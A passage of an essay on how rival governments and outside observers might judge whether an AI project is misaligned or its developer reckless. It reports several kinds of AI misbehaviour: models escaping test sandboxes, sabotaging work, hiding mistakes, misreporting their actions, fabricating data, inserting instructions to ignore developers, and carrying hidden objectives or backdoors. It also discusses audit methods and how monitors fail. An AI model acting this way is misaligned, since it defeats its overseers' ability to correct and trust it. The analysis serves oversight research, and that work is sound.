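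People also disagree about what a failure means. Claude's testers told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from that letter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A company that wants to keep selling its model and a rival looking for a reason to act could each find support in the same transcripts.

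Developers also train away early failures first. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that if developers do this by training the model on similar cases, the warning signs may disappear while the underlying problem remains. This objection will probably weaken as models become more capable and developers learn which failures attract attention.

### Reading a model's aims directly

Interpretability could in principle solve the problem by letting researchers read a system's aims from its internal activity instead of inferring them from behaviour. It would then matter much less whether the system could detect that it was being tested.

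No one can yet fully understand how a model works internally, and two of the leading teams no longer make this their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes make it less likely that observers will be able to fully understand models in the next few years. They do not prove that full understanding is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of current safety problems.

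Evaluators have relied heavily on what models write while they reason, but models can now do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was around 6 minutes. Lindsey gives this trend as a reason to inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 shows that partial readings of that activity are already possible, although the figure depended on one system's interpretation of the readings and another's score.

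Better interpretability would make alignment much easier to observe for developers and anyone they allowed to examine the model. It would help outside observers little, because they can't read a model's internal activity from satellite images or a chat window. A rival state would need the weights or permission to inspect them.

### Evidence of care

Developers currently have no proof that their systems are aligned. If outsiders required it, every leading project would fail, so the requirement could not identify the dangerous ones. An outsider could still treat the lack of proof as a reason to stop all large projects, as MIRI in effect proposes, but that is a different policy from identifying the few that need stopping.

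Outsiders can more reasonably ask what a developer looked for, how likely its methods were to find a problem, who else checked the work, and what it did about any problems it found. Cotra argues that companies should disclose the evidence behind their claims about risk, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is evidence of this sort, as are METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

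In the invented example, such questions might have helped the observer tell the two companies apart. If Birch had never tested its model on work that nobody would review, the observer would have had a reason to press Birch first. If both companies had been equally careful, the observer still would not have known which model was misaligned, and a decision to stop only one would have needed another basis, such as what its owners meant to do with it.

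## What can public models and leaks reveal about a rival's alignment?

A rival government can use the models a developer sells, read what the developer publishes, download the weights if they are public, and study anything that insiders or spies pass on. Access to the laboratory would be better, but few rivals will ever get it. They can also rarely ask the developer what it looked for or who checked its work.

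### Questioning a public model

Anyone with an account can question a public model and look for misbehaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reveals. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every examination with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of examinations.

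The investigator usually caught behaviours that came up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. When it could only chat with the models, it rarely caught those that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. A foreign observer would have the same trouble detecting a model that behaved differently when working for its own developer.

A clean public record therefore rules out only faults that are common or easy to trigger. It is even less reassuring when models can tell that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

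### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones ("instruction hierarchy"), resisted trick prompts meant to get past their refusals (jailbreaking), invented facts (hallucination), or deceived people to pursue some other goal (scheming). Only the scheming tests came close to measuring alignment. Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

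Anthropic's tests measured alignment more directly because they covered sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. That is a serious fault, but it is mostly a failure to refuse, since a model that helps a criminal is doing what its user asked.

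OpenAI cautioned against sweeping claims, because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. The scenarios were also meant to be difficult, so the failure rates did not indicate how often the models misbehaved in ordinary use. The results dated quickly, since OpenAI launched GPT-5 before they came out. Two governments that distrusted each other would probably learn less from such an exercise, because neither would want to switch off its models' safeguards for the other.

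### What American tests of Chinese models measure

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, which now calls it CAISSI. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and cost more to use. It also found that:

- agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task;
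- the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result concerns security, the jailbreak result concerns refusals, and the narratives are political. None of them indicates whether DeepSeek's models have aims that the company did not intend. Later evaluations had a similar focus. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese open-weight model, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. That scope makes sense for an agency concerned with what happens when Americans or criminals use the models, but it does little to help identify a misaligned project.

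The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because it can also mean political agreement. CAISI gave models a "CCP alignment score" in its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and an article in Just Security proposes testing for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" along with jailbreaks and backdoors. A model that repeats the official line may be doing what its developers trained it to do, which makes it aligned with them in the technical sense. Not all Chinese models repeat that line. Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

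In writing to the Commerce Department about CAISI, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quoted an outside researcher's view that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was very good at pursuing a goal "by any means necessary" and had no guardrails to stop it cheating or escaping its sandbox. This describes how the model goes about a task, which matters more for alignment than whether it refuses a bad request. But it is one researcher's judgement, and the official British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was about its hacking skills.

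### Published rules and risk reports

Observers can test a model against documents such as Claude's constitution, because a model that breaks its developer's rules is misaligned by the developer's own standard. These documents are also evidence of what the developer wants, though a hostile project is unlikely to publish its real intentions.

But the rules are often unclear. Researchers working with Anthropic generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles, and found contradictions and ambiguities in the set of rules they examined. Models from the same company also responded very differently to many of the scenarios. An observer therefore cannot predict a model's behaviour from its developer's rules, and may not be able to tell whether a surprising answer breaks them.

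Developers also choose what to disclose. Anthropic's public risk reports omit material that METR has seen. Claims about performance can be selective too. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, put V4 Pro eight months behind American models.

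Most Chinese developers publish almost nothing about safety. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, so missing results are weak evidence of danger, and treating them as strong evidence would mean suspecting nearly every Chinese project.

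### Downloadable weights

An observer who has a model's weights can test it without the developer's involvement. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version. American observers can study most leading Chinese models this way, but Chinese observers have to test the best American models over the internet, on the developer's terms, unless they steal the weights.

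An observer who has the weights can also run tests that a chat window doesn't allow, such as making the model continue raw text or write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Its output may then reveal things it has learned to hide. In the AuditBench experiments, the best of these methods, which used a second AI to prepare many varied texts, raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58%.

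Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well, even though they need the weights. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted in this way may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. A clean examination of the weights is better evidence than a clean chat record, but it is still far from proof.

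### The model outsiders cannot test

The most dangerous system may be one its developer has not released, like the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Even when a company publishes weights, they may not match the version its engineers have been using. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Risk reports can also lag behind the models a company uses internally. The one Bowman and colleagues published in October 2025 covered the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer.

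Tests of a rival's public model could miss a tendency to sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. On most tests unrelated to Anthropic, these models committed no more sabotage than two harmless versions did. The researchers concluded that it should be difficult to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models without examples of the company's internal work, which the company's rivals would not normally have.

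The two harmless versions, which were internal variants with no goal of sabotage, also misbehaved more than the Claude model then in public use. Observers should therefore expect internal models to look worse than released ones, and should not treat all misbehaviour as evidence of a hidden plan.

### How far should a leak change the estimate?

Leaked papers may be an outsider's only evidence about an internal system. Suppose an observer begins by thinking it 30% likely that a rival's internal system is misaligned. The rival's public models behave well. The observer considers this 95% likely if the internal system is aligned and 80% likely if it is misaligned, since the developer may have cleaned up the public version. By Bayes' rule,

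P(misaligned, given clean behaviour) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The clean record barely changes the estimate. If the public models had behaved badly, the estimate would have risen to 63% under the same assumptions, because bad behaviour is four times as likely from a misaligned project (20%) as from an aligned one (5%).

Then a memo leaks in which engineers complain that the internal model hides its mistakes. The observer judges such a leak six times as likely if the system is misaligned as if it is aligned, and so multiplies the odds of misalignment by six. The odds rise from about 0.36 to 1 (the 27% above) to about 2.2 to 1, or 68%.

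However, the memo might be forged. Suppose a genuine memo like this has a 6% chance of surfacing if the system is misaligned and a 1% chance if it is aligned, and that there is a 4% chance of somebody forging one in either case. The total chance of seeing such a memo is then about 10% if the system is misaligned and 5% if it is aligned. Because the leak is only twice as likely under misalignment, the estimate rises to just 42%. Genuine leaks are rare, so even a small chance of forgery removes much of their value as evidence.

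### Planted and selective leaks

A third country might plant a damaging memo to provoke a clash between two rivals, and a competitor might plant one to get the project shut down. The developer might plant reassuring papers about a dangerous system.

In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that documents about an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were forged, partly by comparing them with genuine letters from Niger's government. An observer of a secret AI project may have no genuine documents to compare with a leak, and a forger can now use AI to write thousands of consistent emails and test logs.

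Anyone with a genuine copy of a rival's model could alter it, although forging one from scratch would require weights at least as capable as the rival's. Sheshadri and colleagues needed only 6,000 transcripts or 40,000 AI-written documents to implant a behaviour, and a small team could produce either set. An observer could run a stolen model to establish how capable it was, but might not be able to tell whether its developer or somebody else had made it misbehave.

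A leak can also mislead when every page is genuine. Suppose that even a well-aligned model produces one alarming transcript in every 100,000 conversations. The chance of at least one in a million conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Among a million transcripts, a harmless model and a misaligned one would both almost certainly produce at least one that looks alarming, so a single transcript chosen from that many is almost no evidence of which kind of model wrote it. The observer needs to know how many transcripts the leaker searched and how many were alarming. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, for example, one of the harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Leaked alone, that transcript could easily have passed for proof of sabotage.

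The most useful leaks contain something an outsider can check. For example, if a leaked memo includes a prompt that reportedly makes the model hide its mistakes, an observer can try the prompt on the public version. If it works, the observer has evidence of misbehaviour that does not depend on who wrote the memo. If it fails, the memo may be false, or the developer may have fixed the public version.

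### Would an AI observer judge better?

Even investigators who study a model closely can miss a hidden objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who had not been told what it was investigated the model, and three identified the objective.

Anthropic then had AI agents play the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another program pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were essential. An outsider who can only chat with a model has neither, and one who has downloaded the weights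 usually lacks the training data.

AI observers can do far more work than people, but they do not always draw the right conclusion from it. In the sabotage experiment, an AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. A human researcher read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and correctly classified all five models within two hours. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, so a more careful saboteur might have escaped both the AI auditor and the human researcher.

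AI auditors can also raise false alarms. One tool in the AuditBench experiments altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models altered this way often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A government that believed such a confession could attack a harmless project.

*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors make the models they test look safer than they are, because the auditors either refuse to play malicious users or fail to draw out harmful behaviour. To address this, it presents a system for testing how AI agents respond to such users.

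Newer models will probably make better investigators. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the systems under investigation are improving too.

A government would also have to decide whether to trust its AI observer. The harmless Claude model that gave a false report was acting as a monitor. Someone who could tamper with an observer's training might give it a secret loyalty, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with the models that favoured Russia. The government could compare verdicts from several developers' AI observers, but observers trained on similar material might make the same mistakes.

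If a government can obtain the model its AI observer tested, it can check the observer's accusation by asking for the exact prompts and running them again. An all-clear is harder to check, because repeating the same tests would not reveal whether the observer had avoided the ones most likely to find a problem.

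## What are the signs of a reckless developer?

Observers who cannot tell whether a rival's AI is aligned can still look at how its developer behaves, just as fire insurers who cannot predict which factory will burn check the sprinklers and wiring. A developer's conduct is easier to observe than its model's aims, and it is relevant even for models that are never released. It is the most direct evidence of recklessness, though weaker evidence about the AI itself.

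A sign of carefulness is more informative when fewer careless developers show it. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a safety policy. Finding a policy multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by 95/80, or about 1.2, while finding none divides them by four. If 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would give up a profitable launch over a failed safety test, seeing a developer do so multiplies the odds that it is careful by six. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an observer should pay most attention to conduct that a careless company would find expensive.

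### Written promises

Writing a safety framework takes little effort, and a company that plans to ignore its framework can copy a competitor's. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months and missed the deadline.

A safety framework is stronger evidence of a developer's caution if it could stop a release. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, looked for this power and often did not find it. They advised OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

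Companies can also rewrite a promise once it becomes inconvenient. According to the same reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, and they have a reason to, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to somebody less careful. But such a pledge is least reliable in a close race, when an observer would most want to rely on it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

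### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025, a day after its chatbot had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. The release came without a system card, the document in which AI companies usually describe their safety tests. TechCrunch reported the reaction from researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. In August xAI issued a model card and a revised framework.

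Both critics worked for competitors. Barak acknowledged this and denied that it was his reason for speaking, which outsiders can't check. But anyone could check their main charge, that xAI had not published a system card. Marks also admitted that other companies' release practices had problems. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available, and OpenAI had issued none for GPT-4.1. So the missing card showed that xAI was less open than its rivals usually were, but not how well it had tested the model.

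A fault that lasts for a year is harder to excuse. In July 2026 the Index's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no data on whether its models could do AI research.

### Outside testers and security

A company that invites outsiders to test its models risks embarrassing findings. It can reduce that risk by choosing friendly testers, giving them only a few days, or withholding important material, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on automated research. An observer should ask who chose the testers and whether they could publish an unfavourable verdict without the company's consent.

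Security failures can be revealing because security is mostly invisible until it fails. OpenAI did not learn of its models' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports, from the company's own account, that by November OpenAI was monitoring all activity by its most capable research models and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. An outsider cannot easily verify the 35-second figure. The week-long delay is more useful evidence because it describes what happened in a real emergency, and it is hard to see why a company would invent it.

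### Dissent and departures

Employees usually know about skipped tests and ignored warnings before anyone else does, so it is worth watching how a company treats those who object. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the Index's reviewers concluded that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company dropped the condition. That same month Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

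Resignations can be an early sign of recklessness. In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that before this change of tone, employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings.

Counting departures would be misleading, because people also leave AI companies for higher pay or to found their own, and a company that never hired a safety team will have no resignations from one. A departure is most informative when the person leaving names a particular decision that others can check and has no stake in a competitor.

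### Incident reports

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One unreleased model had inserted directions to ignore developer messages into its own working summaries, 27 of which OpenAI identified. Another had searched public code for exposed access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the figures it was looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to conceal its mistakes during training. OpenAI also gave itself six business days to publish simple cases, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Staff who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

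A hostile reader might conclude that OpenAI was the most dangerous developer in the industry. The number of incidents that a company publishes, however, is

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose a careful company has ten incidents, notices nine and publishes six, while a careless one has forty, notices ten and publishes one. An observer who ranked the two by published incidents would act against the careful company, even though the careless one had four times as many incidents.

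Disclosure can also expose a developer to lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court to order better safeguards. The lawsuit may well make OpenAI safer, but it may also lead other developers to publish less.

A more useful sign is who discovered an incident, and how soon. Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself. In September, OpenAI's own monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Two cases prove little, but a company that finds a growing share of its accidents itself is probably improving.

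### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to a Reuters story published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) gives the reasons reported by the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

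OpenAI ran a test that its model could fail, and gave up a launch when it did. This was a costly signal, meaning an act that reveals an actor's intentions because someone with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. But the news also showed that OpenAI had built a model that deceived its users more than its previous one had. An observer should therefore think OpenAI less reckless than before, but its unreleased model more likely to be misaligned. A government that reacted only to the evidence of misalignment would be punishing the company for testing, which could discourage other developers from doing the same.

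Postponing the model cost OpenAI only weeks of sales, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay may also have cost less than usual because the company was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of the earlier Astra model had already led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The disclosure was not entirely spontaneous, since Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the confirmation followed the Journal's article of the same day.

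This delay was one of a series, which makes it less likely to have been a mere gesture. OpenAI had paused new training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August it suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that it also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. Most of these steps followed an accident or an alarming test result, so they are good evidence of how OpenAI responds to a problem but weaker evidence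 that it would have looked for one unprompted.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on many of these signs. For the July 2026 edition of its Index, it gathered public documents and companies' survey answers covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the domains.

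| Company | Overall grade (score) | Previous grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F | D |
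| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's, and six of the nine companies failed it. If an F there were enough to call a developer reckless, two-thirds of the companies would count as reckless. The other three companies also got poor grades, so the Index is more useful for ranking developers than for certifying any of them as safe.

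Every company scored at least as high for information sharing as for risk assessment. That may be because publishing is easier than testing, but the reviewers could also only credit tests they knew about, so a company that tested thoroughly in private would look careless. The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's response to it.

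eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. They also say little about what a company's customers do with its AI. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that top-ranked Anthropic faced questions about whether its technology had helped select targets for a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A developer can be careful about losing control of its AI and still supply it for purposes that another country considers hostile.

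### What the new laws reveal

Three American states have laws requiring some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The Paypers, a trade publication, wrote in November 2026 that the act will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for a state law.

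When these laws require every large developer to publish a framework, having one no longer distinguishes a careful company, though refusing to publish one becomes much more suspicious. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Observers have to compare what the frameworks contain and, above all, check whether companies follow them. The Illinois audits may help most here, because auditors can examine records that outsiders never see. But a company could pass its audit by making only vague or minimal promises.

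The reporting rules also leave out many near misses. California's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and greatly increased catastrophic risk, so a model that hides its mistakes in training may not qualify. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing its six cases voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. And companies send incident reports to the state government confidentially, so a rival power may learn no more than the public does.

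### How an organisation drifts into recklessness

Few organisations decide to be reckless. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA became reckless through a long series of decisions that seemed reasonable to the people who made them. The shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although their design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a safe margin, and kept flying. When more damage appeared, they treated it as an expected and acceptable risk.

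On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan called the whole process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would have found little wrong.

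The shuttle's record had been falsely reassuring. Even if each flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance of all 24 flights before Challenger's last being safe.

AI developers could drift in the same way. The incidents OpenAI disclosed go back to October 2025, when a model uploaded data to a public website without asking its user. An upload like this looks trivial, and staff who saw several do no harm might stop investigating them. The weakened pause pledges resemble NASA's case more closely, because the companies changed their standards as their models grew more powerful. The Index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

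Standards sometimes deserve to change, because early thresholds were guesses, and the timing of a change can help show the reason for it. A company that argues for a looser limit long before any of its models comes near it may be acting on better evidence. If it loosens the limit just as a model is about to exceed it, the product schedule is the likelier reason. OpenAI kept its standard and gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to find out whether OpenAI then applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra.

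### Which signs are hard to copy

Careless developers would struggle most to imitate conduct that makes them lose money or control, such as letting outside testers publish bad results, withdrawing finished products, and telling the victims of an accident before the press finds out. They would also have to keep this up when a competitor was about to overtake them. They could much more easily match a published framework, a list of safety staff or a worried speech by the chief executive. The Index's reviewers found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

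Even signs that require a sacrifice, such as delaying a release, will lose value if observers openly rely on them. A company whose model was late for technical reasons could claim it had delayed the model for safety. Observers can guard against this by looking for details that would be awkward to invent, such as the test the model failed and its score.

### Projects with no public record

A military laboratory may publish no framework, report no incidents and forbid its staff to talk whether or not it is careful, so its silence is almost no evidence either way. The same problem affects Chinese companies to a lesser degree. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no full safety framework, and the Index's reviewers attributed all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. A company may be complying with rules without foreigners ever seeing the records.

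State secrecy can hide even a disaster. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and contaminated thousands of square kilometres. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. American intelligence had learned of it decades earlier but kept quiet, so the public relied on an account published in 1976 by Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist. An accident in a secret AI project might leave no such physical evidence. Without an inside account from a spy or defector, observers will judge how careful such a project is mostly by what they already thought of the government running it.

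## Can small actors and modified open models be detected?

Even a secret military laboratory needs a building, staff and electricity, but someone modifying an open-weight model may need only a rented server for an afternoon, because the original developer has already paid for the expensive initial training.

### Why modifying a model is cheap

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. Businesses do it routinely, for instance to teach a model their own terminology. A standard approximation for the computing involved is

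training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI estimates that its original training took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 13 million times less. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much arithmetic in fifteen minutes, though the model is too large for one chip's memory and would need a server with several. The limit on such training in MIRI's draft treaty is about 280,000 times higher.

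Fine-tuning this light mostly changes how a model behaves, but longer training can also add abilities. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said that all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyberattack skills.

People can also remove the safeguards from published weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, because copies can run on private systems that nobody monitors. Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their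 models, whereas Z.ai cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Misalignment by accident

Removing safeguards is deliberate, but a developer can also make a model misaligned by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in February 2025 and called the effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

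After being trained on bad code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The 20% may exaggerate the effect because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

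The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code for users who said they wanted it for educational purposes. Neither model became misaligned in the original tests (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). The educational version is the more revealing control because its training data had the same answers as the harmful version and differed only in the requests. The misaligned model had apparently learned something from the deception as well as from the code.

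Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a possible mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a pattern of internal activity, called the "toxic persona", that is strongest when a model processes the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. The paper proposes that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code brings out the sort of character who would write it. Giordani instead attributes the misalignment to the erosion of earlier alignment training. On either account, the group doing the fine-tuning does not have to teach the model to be malicious.

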